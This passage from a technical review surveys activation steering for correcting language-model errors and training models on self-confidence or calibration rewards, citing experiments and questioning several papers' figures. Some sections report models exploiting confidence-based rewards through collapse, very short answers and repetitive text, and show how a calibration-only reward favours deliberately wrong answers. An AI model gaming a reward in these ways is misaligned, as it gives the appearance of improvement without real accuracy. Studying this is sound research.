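Steering can make a model decline more questions or, as Braun and colleagues showed, hesitate over simple ones. A more ambitious proposal is to use steering to turn wrong answers into right ones. If a probe can detect errors from a model's activations, some direction must separate the activations of right and wrong answers. Pushing the activations along that direction while the model writes might correct the answer without extra samples or searches.

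Correcting wrong answers by changing activations requires more than an accurate probe. A probe can predict errors from any pattern in the activations that accompanies them, but steering works only if the pattern helps cause the errors.

### The original method and its benchmark

The best-known version of the proposal is *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), a method developed on Meta's LLaMA models. It changes the output of attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens:

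1. Run the model on questions paired with true and false answers, and record each head's activations at the end of the answer.
2. Train a probe on each head, and select the few heads whose probes best separate true answers from false ones.
3. For each selected head, subtract the average activations for false answers from the average for true ones, and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction θ.
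4. At every token the model generates, change the head's activations from h to h + ασθ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, so heads whose activations vary more in that direction are shifted further. The constant α sets the overall strength of the shift.

The researchers tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The best probes labeled answers as true or false with about 83% accuracy, but the model's answers were right only 30% of the time. *Inference-Time Intervention* takes this gap as a sign that the model has knowledge it doesn't use. But part of the gap exists because the tasks differ, since guessing gets about half the labels right but seldom produces a true answer.

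Steering doubled the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. The score combines truthfulness with informativeness, because a model that declined every question would never say anything false. Steering for truthfulness could also make the model less helpful.

Later work has raised doubts about TruthfulQA. *HalluLens* (2025) points out that some of its reference answers are wrong or outdated. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple classifier could often pick out the correct answers from six surface features of the text alone. A probe trained on these answers may therefore partly learn how true answers are worded, and a steering vector may push the model towards that wording. This problem affects the 83% more directly than Alpaca's score, which comes from answers the model wrote itself. Namjoo and colleagues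 have released a version of the benchmark in which surface features predict correctness little better than chance, which would allow a cleaner test.

### Steering when the model usually knows the answer

The medical exam questions in Liu's study should have been a favourable case for steering. Llama-3.1-8B answered each of the 10,178 questions ten times. Liu labelled a wrong attempt *overthinking* if it was longer than 200 tokens, as nearly all were, and the model got the same question right at least six times. These attempts made up 31% of all wrong ones. To correct them, steering only had to make the model answer correctly on questions it already got right most of the time.

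The probe for overthinking failures was weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract gives its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on the two groups, as 71.6%, where guessing would score 50%. In the body of the paper, 71.6% is the plain accuracy, compared with 66.7% from always guessing the larger group, and the balanced accuracy is 62.3%. The results for each group support the lower figure, since the probe recognised 90% of the other failures but only 34% of the overthinking ones, an average of 62%. Another probe separated overthinking failures from right answers with 81.5% accuracy, but steering based on this contrast still gave no reliable gain.

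To build the steering vectors, Liu sorted the remaining failures into missing facts and faulty logic, leaving out unclear cases. The vector for each type of failure is

v = (average activations for right answers − average for that failure), scaled to a length of 1

The main tests used 1,273 new questions:

| Change to the activations | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Add the vector for the detected type of failure | −0.2 |
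| Add such vectors at three layers | +0.2 |
| Add such vectors at five layers | −1.6 |
| Add vectors calculated at the end of the question | +0.2 to +1.6 |
| Add the vector shared by all types of failure | −12.1 |
| Erase the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
| Erase a random direction (average of ten) | +0.3 |
| Edit the activations with a small trained network | +2.8 |

For the vector matched to the detected failure, the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.8 to +2.4 points, so this test alone cannot rule out a small benefit. None of the 29 configurations with fixed vectors gave a reliable gain. Liu argues that together they are much stronger evidence, although they all used the same questions and so are not independent. Nine configurations on Qwen2.5-7B also changed accuracy by less than one point.

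Although steering brought no improvement, it changed between 38% and 56% of the answers in three conditions that Liu examined more closely. With the shared vector and the overthinking vector, 2 to 3.6 times as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and the model increasingly favoured one answer option. The same software could also steer the model's refusals, so a programming fault is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement.

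### The entanglement account

Liu's explanation is that the error signal is entangled with the computation the model needs to answer the question. On average, about 88% of the vector for each type of failure lies along a shared direction from wrong answers to right ones, and the other 12% is specific to that type.

This overlap is a bigger problem for steering than for probing. Suppose a steering vector changes the shared part of the activations by seven units for every unit it changes the part specific to overthinking. A probe can give the shared part little weight and detect overthinking from the smaller, specific part. Steering changes both parts, so steering strongly enough to remove the error also disturbs anything else that depends on the shared part.

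Adding the shared vector, which points towards the average right answer, lowered accuracy by 12.1 points, or about 154 questions. This drop is evidence that the model depends on the shared part, whereas the overlap alone shows only that different failures look alike.

Erasure gives further evidence. If d is the overthinking direction, with a length of 1, erasing it changes the activations h to

h − (d · h)d

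This corrected 131 answers and made 177 correct answers wrong, a net loss of 3.6 points. Erasing ten random directions changed accuracy by +0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. The overthinking result is about two standard deviations below that average, which is suggestive but not overwhelming. The abstract attributes the result to LEACE, an established erasure method, but according to a footnote, Liu used a simpler procedure and did not test full LEACE. A variant that adjusted for the normal spread of the activations lost 2.1 points, which could be due to chance.

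Liu acknowledges that another explanation fits equally well. The model may need the overthinking direction itself to reason correctly, so that any change to it does harm. In that case, there may be nothing separate to remove, whereas if the error signal is entangled with useful computation, a more precise edit might remove the error and leave the rest intact.

The small trained network's results slightly favour entanglement because the network could make a different change for each input. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 right answers wrong. If the network had no real benefit, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in 40, which is weak evidence given how many interventions Liu tried.

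Liu also compares overthinking with refusal, a behaviour that researchers can steer. By the same measure, 99.9% of the refusal vector is specific to refusal. This fits the idea that steering needs a well-separated direction, but two behaviours are too few to establish a general rule.

Steering even a well-separated behaviour can make a model less accurate. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that finds and adjusts interpretable features to produce a requested behaviour, such as humour or a formal tone. Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, but it lowered Llama-8B's accuracy on 171 general-knowledge questions from 64.1% to 46.3%, and Llama-70B's from 85.5% to 73.4%. Prompting for the same behaviours did not lower accuracy. To improve accuracy overall, a method for correcting errors has to fix more answers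 than this kind of disruption makes wrong.

### Testing other models and other directions

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, used 500 trivia questions to look for the same gap in seven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers, and added it just before the first token of the answer. They tried three strengths in each direction, for a total of 42 combinations of model and setting, and none corrected any wrong answers.

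A result of exactly zero corrections is surprising, because Qwen2.5-7B got about 180 questions wrong and steering that changes many answers should correct a few by luck. Roy and colleagues also report zero corrections when they sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, although random sampling alone should sometimes correct a wrong answer. They don't report how many answers the steering changed. The steering may have been too weak or too brief to matter, or there may be a problem with the scoring.

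The test was also narrow, using one type of vector at one position and mainly at one layer, although a further check at the final layer gave the same result. *Inference-Time Intervention*, by contrast, changes several heads at every token. Changing activations can't supply facts a model never learned, and the smallest models probably didn't know most of the answers. GPT-2 Small got only 13.2% right.

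In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, confidence calculated from the output probabilities predicted errors better than the probes did. In Pythia-6.9B, the AUROC was 0.761 for confidence and 0.660 for the probe. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.752 for confidence and 0.671 for the probe. These figures, from the paper's table, give gaps of 0.101 and 0.081, but the gaps stated in its text are 0.157 and 0.087. The probe's remaining advantage is that it can give a warning before the answer begins.

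Perhaps steering fails because the direction that best detects errors isn't the one that best corrects them. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* with a very small model of 3 million parameters, trained from scratch on number puzzles called ChainSearch. In one puzzle, the model has to combine some of the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 to make 425. If it starts with 10 × 50 = 500, it can subtract 75 and finish, but if it starts with 6 × 75 = 450, it can't reach the target without going back. A program can check after every move whether the target is still reachable, so the labels are exact.

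By the end of a solution, a probe on the model's activations could predict whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of about 0.94 on held-out puzzles. Prediction is easier at that point because the model has already written most of the solution, but the probe was also well above chance early on.

Nwadike and colleagues then built steering vectors in three ways. They used the probe's weights, the difference between average activations, and a vector that they optimised directly to make a correct final answer more likely. The optimised vector doesn't depend on a probe, so it is a good test of whether a better direction exists. These are some of the results from steering attention heads on 256 held-out puzzles:

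| Vector | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weights, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |
| Difference between averages, best result | 5 | 4 |
| Directly optimised, best result | 5 | 3 |

The best net gain was two puzzles, or 0.8 points. The sample is too small to rule out a benefit of a point or two, but a large benefit is unlikely with these settings. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

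The directions also depended on how correctness was defined. Even in the attention heads, where the directions were most stable, the one for "the target is still within reach" was typically about 60 degrees from the one for "the final answer will be right". The target can be within reach at one step, out of reach at the next, and within reach again after the model returns to an earlier move, so one fixed vector may not suit every step.

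### Choosing which self-checks to keep

A system could also use a probe to determine when not to intervene on the model. Reasoning models often check their work, but most of these checks don't change the answer. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) steered Qwen3 models away from checking to save tokens.

The method uses one model to describe activations in words and another to turn descriptions back into activations. Where the reasoning model was about to express doubt, Vitenko edited the description to predict the next step of the solution instead. The steering vector was the average difference between the activations for the edited and original descriptions, and the system added it at paragraph breaks.

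On the full GSM8K test, the 1.7-billion-parameter model used 45.8% fewer tokens and lost 0.82 points of accuracy. On MATH-500, it used 31.3% fewer tokens and lost 3.05 points overall and 8.2 points on the hardest problems. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points at all four model sizes, up to 235 billion parameters. One likely reason is that hard problems need more of the checks that the steering removes.

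To identify those checks, Vitenko asked the model for an answer before and after every check in 1,000 reasoning chains. Only 1.8% of the checks turned a wrong answer into a right one, while 41% left a right answer unchanged. A probe could predict at a paragraph break whether a useful check was about to start, with an AUROC of 0.84. When it predicted one, the system did not steer at that break or the next three.

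The probe's information brought no measurable benefit over skipping the same share of paragraph breaks at random, which is the fair comparison. On 400 hard maths problems, the system with the probe was 1.0 point less accurate than the random one, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to +0.6. It saved 20.1% of tokens, compared with 29.5% for the random one.

This may be partly because useful checks are so rare. Even with an AUROC of 0.84, most of the probe's warnings would be false alarms. Steering also changes the activations that the probe reads later in the chain, and Vitenko had trained the probe on chains without steering.

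A steering vector built only from redundant checks was almost identical to one built from useful checks, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99 (1 means the same direction). The probe could partly distinguish the two kinds of check, but the steering vector suppressed both. Liu found a similar overlap in medical reasoning.

More checking didn't help either. Reversing the vector at low strength raised the average number of paragraphs expressing doubt from 28.7 to 53.2 per solution. Accuracy fell by 0.62 points, with a confidence interval for the change from −3.50 to +2.25.

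### Corrections that worked

Some interventions have corrected errors. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) introduced Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), which examines how a model computes each reasoning step. They replaced parts of Llama-3.1-8B with *transcoders*, networks that imitate those parts using a small number of active, interpretable features. For each step, CRV builds a graph of how the features influence one another and the output. A classifier then predicts whether the step is right from properties of the graph, such as the number of active features.

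On synthetic arithmetic problems, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.765 for the best existing method. On GSM8K, it reached 0.702, compared with 0.626. When trained on arithmetic and tested on GSM8K, it reached only 0.570, so different tasks seem to produce different signs of error.

The researchers also used the graph to decide what to change. Given the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then calculated 7 × 14 = 98 instead of adding the other 7 first. CRV flagged the step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero and ran the step again, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was not active enough.

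These two cases show that changing a specific part of the computation can correct an error, but they don't establish a success rate. Zhao and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, not a general solution. The timing of the change also matters, because the model needs multiplication in the next step. An automatic version would need to avoid disturbing correct steps, which would be difficult with the current classifier because catching 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps would also mean flagging 37% of the correct ones.

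In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) studied when a model settles on an answer. They told Llama-3.2-3B that a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and asked for the profit or loss if it sells for 25.75. The book cost 25, so the answer is a 3% profit, but the model answered a 3% loss. The researchers had the model continue its solution from each token many times and recorded how often it reached each answer. At token 114 the model wrote "loss", and the probability of the right answer dropped sharply.

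They built a steering vector from 500 solutions that ended in the target answer and 500 that ended in a different one. They added it starting at various points in the original solution and measured how much more often the model reached the target answer. Steering worked fairly well before token 114 and hardly at all afterwards. Across token positions, its success correlated at 0.57 with the probability that the model would reach the target answer without steering.

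The evidence comes from four questions and one small model. The method also needs the right answer in advance, plus 500 solutions in which the model reached it, so it can't correct an answer that nobody has checked. Changing the activations may have stopped working after token 114 simply because the word "loss" was already in the text, and the model would have had to contradict what it had written.

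*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that a model's activations affect whether it reconsiders an answer, beyond the effect of the wording of its reasoning. Adding a confidence direction at the last token of a sentence that proposed an answer influenced whether the model reconsidered it, and did so more reliably than changing how confident the reasoning text sounded. But a model that reconsiders may still not find the right answer.

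### Missing knowledge, timing or entangled directions

The experiments differ in what the model knew, when the researchers intervened and what the vector represented:

| Study | Was the knowledge available? | When did steering start? | What did the vector represent? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inference-Time Intervention* | Probably, for many questions | At every generated token | Truth in general | Score doubled |
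| Liu | Yes, for overthinking failures | During generation | Correctness or a type of failure | No reliable gain |
| Roy and colleagues | Often not | Before the answer | Correctness in general | No corrections |
| Nwadike and colleagues | Yes, apart from the search itself | Before the first move or later | Correctness in general | No consistent gain |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | At the faulty step | One operation | Two errors corrected |
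| Zur and colleagues | Yes, in some samples | At various tokens | One particular answer | Worked before commitment |

Missing knowledge explains some failures, especially those of the smallest models on trivia. It can't explain the overthinking failures, since the model got those questions right in at least six of ten attempts. It also doesn't explain the failures on number puzzles, where the prompt supplied all the numbers and the rules were simple.

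Timing seems to matter but isn't enough, since steering before the first move of a number puzzle still brought no consistent gain. Some errors may also lack a clear moment to intervene. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) distinguishes failures where a model commits to a reasoning path early from those where it stays uncertain throughout. In the first kind, uncertainty is most informative at a *commitment point* partway through the chain. The second kind has no such point, and uncertainty keeps getting more informative until the end.

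Adjusting the steering as uncertainty changes might handle these differences better, as the gains from training-free uncertainty-guided steering suggest. But when Liu used a probe to decide when to steer on 300 medical questions, accuracy did not improve significantly.

The most important difference may be what the vector represents. A general correctness vector is an average over many questions with different answers, so it can't contain the answer to any one of them. It may mostly capture what right answers have in common, such as fluency or confidence. The vectors that corrected reasoning errors instead represented a particular answer or operation.

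*Inference-Time Intervention* is the main exception, which may be because it was tested on TruthfulQA. Many of that benchmark's false answers repeat popular misconceptions, so making the model more cautious in general could improve its answers to many different questions. No similar general change would correct wrong answers on medical exams or number puzzles.

No study in the table compares general and specific vectors on the same questions, both before and after the model commits to an answer. Such a test would help separate the effect of when a vector is applied from the effect of its direction. Specific vectors are also harder to use in practice, because someone must first work out which answer or operation the model needs.

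On the medical questions, Liu got better results by running the model several times without changing its activations. A majority vote over ten attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points to 72.7%, and choosing the attempt that a correctness probe scored highest raised it by 5.3 points to 70.7%. With three attempts, the probe reached 70.6% and the vote 69.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. At least one of the ten attempts was right on 94.2% of the questions, but some of those right answers will have been lucky guesses because the questions were multiple-choice.

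## Training a model on its own uncertainty

Steering changes a model's activations only while it writes. Training changes the model's weights, so the effect lasts and the model needs no extra step when it answers. A developer can turn an uncertainty signal into a training reward in three ways, which differ in how much evidence they take from outside the model:

| What earns the reward | Outside evidence | Aim |
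|---|---|---|
| High confidence | None | More right answers |
| Stated confidence that matches the result | Right answers to the training questions | Accurate confidence |
| A good score from a probe | The labels that trained the probe | Fewer false statements |

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that rewards that depend less on independent evidence are more vulnerable to miscalibration, correlated errors and exploitation. By that standard, rewarding confidence alone is the riskiest of the three.

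### Rewarding confidence

Most of these experiments use *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1. The model writes several answers to one question, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. Its *advantage* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The training step makes tokens more likely if their answer has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one. GRPO also limits the size of each step and subtracts a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the original model, to keep the model from changing too much.

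Normally the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which requires an answer key. Intuitor, a method from Zhao and colleagues, uses the model's self-certainty as the reward instead. Suppose four answers have self-certainty scores of 10, 11, 12 and 15. Subtracting the average, 12, and dividing by the standard deviation, 1.87, gives advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training then makes the model more likely to write the fourth answer, even if it is wrong. If all four answers are wrong, the normal reward is 0 for each and the model learns nothing from the question, but Intuitor still reinforces the most confident one.

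GRPO compares answers to the same question, so Intuitor depends on how well self-certainty separates correct from incorrect answers to that question. When Zhou and colleagues tested this on five reasoning models, self-certainty had an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition problems from MATH, with these results:

| Training reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
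|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Right answer | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Agreement with the most common answer | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Intuitor scored 2.4 and 3.4 points below GRPO on maths, although the abstract says that it matches GRPO there. It did clearly better than GRPO on the two programming benchmarks, even though the training contained no programming problems.

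The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. The original model responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, and training taught it to give usable answers. It probably didn't learn that much school maths from its own confidence.

### Early gains and later decline

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, followed what happens as training continues. They used the same 7,500 problems and the same penalty strength (β = 0.005), with self-certainty and two entropy-based measures as rewards. These are the MATH500 results for self-certainty:

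| Training steps | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |

The first model peaked at about 20 steps and ended below its starting point. The second, which had already been trained to follow instructions, got worse from the start. The third, which had already been trained on a large amount of maths, kept improving. Zhao and colleagues did not report a decline for Qwen2.5-3B, so the timing of any decline probably depends on other details of the training.

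The choice of reward matters too. When low token entropy was the reward, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 59.1% to 79.8% at step 60 and was 78.8% at step 80. When self-certainty was the reward, the score fell to 52.2%. Training Qwen2.5-3B with either entropy reward broke down within 40 steps.

Much of the early gain came from the answer format. The model had to put its final answer in a box, and a right answer outside the box didn't count. For Qwen2.5-3B, the breakdown on MATH500 was:

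| Training steps | Right, in the box | Right, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

In the first 20 steps, the score rose by 28 answers while the number of right answers in any format fell by two. The published table lists 235 right answers at step 40, but its breakdown adds up to 261, so the totals for right and wrong answers seem to have been swapped. Reasoning did decline, but by less than the paper states.

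One problem shows both phases. Asked for the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1, Qwen3-1.7B found the right answer, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking it until it reached the length limit. After 40 steps of training to lower its token entropy, it gave a short, correct solution. After 80 steps, it miscalculated 5x + 7x − 12x − 8x − 5x as −5x and boxed the wrong result without checking.

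Training made the model use words such as "wait" and "but" less often. These words often mark a point where the reasoning could change direction. Zhang and colleagues argue that this decline first corrects the model's excessive hesitation and then stops it from catching mistakes. This would also explain why instruction-tuned models gain little from the training, since they start with lower entropy. When they blended the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, only the blends with higher starting entropy improved.

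### The sharpening mechanism

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the rise with a calculation. They consider a reward of 1 for every answer that matches the group's most common answer and 0 for the rest, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the reward stays fixed, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

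p(answer) × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the majority answer has a probability of 0.6 and β is 0.5. Its new probability is

0.6e² / (0.6e² + 0.4) = 4.43 / 4.83 ≈ 0.92

This calculation doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Accuracy on the question rises from 60% to 92% if the answer is right, and falls from 40% to 8% if it is wrong and all the other answers were right. Because training strengthens a preference the model already had, He and colleagues call this *sharpening*.

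A real training step moves the probability only part of the way to 0.92. He and colleagues measure the penalty from the current model in each round, so the probability keeps rising towards 1. If they always measured it from the original model, the optimum would stay at 0.92. But with a β of 0.005, the odds of the majority answer would grow by a factor of e²⁰⁰, so the penalty would hardly restrain the model in either case.

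Sharpening can still help a model that is right more often than not. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.6 on seven out of ten questions. On the other three, it gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.6. Its average accuracy is 54%. Complete sharpening would raise this to 70%, the same score a majority vote over many answers would have reached before training. The trained model would need only one answer per question to reach that score, but it would not solve any question on which the vote was wrong.

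This explains why accuracy rises and what limits it, but not why it falls. If the majority answers never changed, accuracy would level off at 70%. But the model uses the same weights for every question, so training on one question can change its most common answer to another.

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems with five different rewards for confidence or agreement. With the majority reward, the model at first matched or beat a model that learned from correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Changing the training settings delayed this collapse but almost never prevented it. Even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

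How the model failed depended on the reward. Rewarding self-certainty or majority agreement led to a gradual decline. Rewarding the product of the token probabilities produced very short answers, since each extra token lowers the product. The two entropy-based rewards led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict.

He and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training made the model more certain of its most likely answer without changing whether that answer was right. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

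### Small datasets

The collapse did not occur when the training set was small. Over 600 steps, the model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but it learned to exploit the reward with 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set changes the model's behaviour on those problems but has little effect on its behaviour in general. After training on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057, about half the divergence after training on 512.

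This makes the method more suitable for *test-time training*, in which a model trains on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the solutions. When Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained on the 40 problems of a maths competition, its accuracy rose and stayed up on both those problems and AIME 2024.

Training can improve accuracy even when the majority answers are wrong. In another test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, the most common answer was wrong on all of them, but accuracy on two other competitions had improved. The model can't have improved by learning correct solutions to the training problems. It may have picked up a general habit, such as finishing with a clear answer, as Qwen2.5-3B did in *No Free Lunch*.

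He and colleagues also propose using the time until collapse to choose which model to train. Among seven models, those that took longest to collapse when trained with the majority reward gained most from ordinary training on right answers. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training. They say it needs no answer key, but measuring collapse does require one, because they define it as the step at which less than 1% of the rewards agree with those based on right answers.

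### Code reasoning

Agreement-based rewards are harder to apply to programs, because two correct programs can look quite different. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested four confidence rewards on 6,753 programming problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output.

Low token entropy, the best of the four, reached 16.6% on LiveCodeBench at step 30 and then declined. GRPO with real test cases improved more slowly, to 15.4% at step 100. Self-certainty did worst, falling to 9.3% by step 200.

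All four rewards shortened the answers, from an average of about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, while the model that trained on test cases still wrote about 5,300. This shortening may explain part of the early gain, since the limit was 8,192 tokens and the original model must often have come close to it. When Jin and colleagues raised the limit to about 16,000 tokens, GRPO scored 17.9% at step 80, compared with 14.7% and 14.0% for the two best confidence rewards.

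Jin and colleagues tested whether a short period of confidence training helps prepare a model for ordinary training. They continued with GRPO from several points in the self-certainty run and found no significant benefit over starting from scratch. They recommend finding a way to check the programs where possible, and otherwise using confidence rewards only early in training.

### Sustaining the gains

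In October 2026, Lu, Yang and colleagues, in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, proposed a stricter version of the self-certainty reward. They had found that Intuitor's average score can hide large differences between tokens. Rewarding only the most certain tokens in each answer gave fast gains that later disappeared, while rewarding only the least certain ones preserved more of the improvement. Their method, SIF, uses the whole range:

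1. Generate several answers to a question and exclude those that are too short.
2. Sort each answer's token scores from highest to lowest, and average them in several windows spread across the ranking.
3. Compare the answers in pairs. One beats another if its average is higher in enough of the windows.
4. Give a reward of 1 to each answer that beats at least three-quarters of the others, and 0 to the rest. Skip the question if all the rewards are equal.

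With eight eligible answers, an answer has to beat six of the other seven to earn a reward, and a few extremely confident passages are no longer enough. The minimum length also discourages the kind of shortening Jin and colleagues saw.

Lu and colleagues trained three small models on MATH and tested them on 12 maths and science benchmarks. The average scores for SIF are from the end of training, while those for the other methods are from the point in training with the highest validation accuracy.

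| Training reward | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 24.0% | 39.2% |
| Intuitor | 24.9% | 34.5% | 43.5% |
| Majority agreement | 27.1% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| SIF | 26.2% | 39.2% | 45.3% |
| Right answer | 27.6% | 36.1% | 43.8% |

SIF beat Intuitor on all three models, even though the comparison favoured Intuitor, whose validation accuracy later fell to zero on two of them. But the simpler majority reward did better than SIF on Llama. SIF's score also declined somewhat on Qwen3-1.7B, from 46.6% at its best checkpoint to 45.3% at its last.

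SIF beat training on correct answers for both Qwen models, which is surprising because a reward with no information about correctness should not normally do better than one that has it. The training on correct answers may have used poorly chosen settings, or SIF may have improved something other than reasoning, such as how the models use the available length. The gains were also uneven, and Qwen3-1.7B's score on GSM8K fell from 88.1% to 83.6%.

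### Filtering the training data

Uncertainty can also determine which examples a model learns from. In *Towards agents that know when they don't know*, Stoisser et al. (2025) applied this to predicting the effects of biological perturbations, a task where laboratory results are expensive. They sampled several reasoning chains per question, measured uncertainty by the agreement among answers and the probability of the text, and trained a model to imitate the chains with low uncertainty.

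The selected chains were more accurate than the full set. Training on them gave better results than training on unfiltered chains, and came closer to the results of training on real labels. Filtering each class of answer separately helped, because typical uncertainty differed between classes and a single cut-off would have favoured some classes.

A model is less likely to exploit a confidence filter than a confidence reward. Researchers score the examples once, before training, so the model cannot learn which kinds of text raise the score. It can still learn confident mistakes that pass the filter.

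### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer who has right answers can reward a model for knowing how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model reason, give an answer, analyse its uncertainty and state a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the *Brier score*, a squared error that weather forecasters have long used. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

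p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

This is highest when q = p, where it equals p², so whatever answer the model gives, it does best to state the true probability that the answer is right. Since p² grows with p, it also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

The table shows the average reward when the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right:

| Behaviour | Correctness only | Squared error only | Both |
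|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer, 90% confidence | 0.30 | −0.57 | −0.27 |
| Best answer, 30% confidence | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| Deliberately wrong answer, 0% confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reward based only on correctness doesn't penalise a model for guessing with high confidence. If training only penalises the squared error in the model's stated confidence, the model scores best by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. The combined reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be correct and states its confidence accurately.

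Some other penalties for inaccurate confidence lack this property. The logarithmic penalty, for example, has no upper limit. If it replaced the squared error, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would score 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, so the deliberately wrong answer would again be better. The same is true whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

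The combined reward doesn't teach a model to decline to answer, because even an answer that is unlikely to be correct earns slightly more than zero on average if the model states its low confidence. A developer who wants the model to decline still has to set a threshold for q below which it doesn't answer.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, removing some of the paragraphs needed for the answer so that the available evidence varied. Calibration errors are in percentage points:

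| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated | 39.7% | 53 | 0.54 | 40 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 | 46 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 7 | 0.66 | 24 |
| Correctness reward, token probability of the answer | 63.0% | 36 | 0.72 | 42 |
| Combined reward, stated | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 21 |

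The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. It also improved calibration on the other datasets, where training for correctness alone had made it worse, but an error of 21 points is still large. On unfamiliar questions, the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

On HotpotQA, the token probabilities of the model trained with the ordinary reward ranked answers slightly better than the new stated confidence did. Rescaling those probabilities might have corrected much of their calibration error on that dataset without new training. On the other six datasets, the stated confidence ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.60 for the token probabilities.

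In maths, the combined reward reduced the calibration error from 26 to 10 points and left accuracy almost unchanged at 72.7%. A separate classifier achieved the same calibration and a better AUROC (0.78 compared with 0.67), but it requires training and running a second large model.

The improvement came mainly from the reward, not from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues added that request to the prompt of the model trained with the correctness reward, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. Removing the request from the prompt of the model trained with the combined reward raised the error from 3 to 9 points and made responses less than half as long.

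### Learning from agreement

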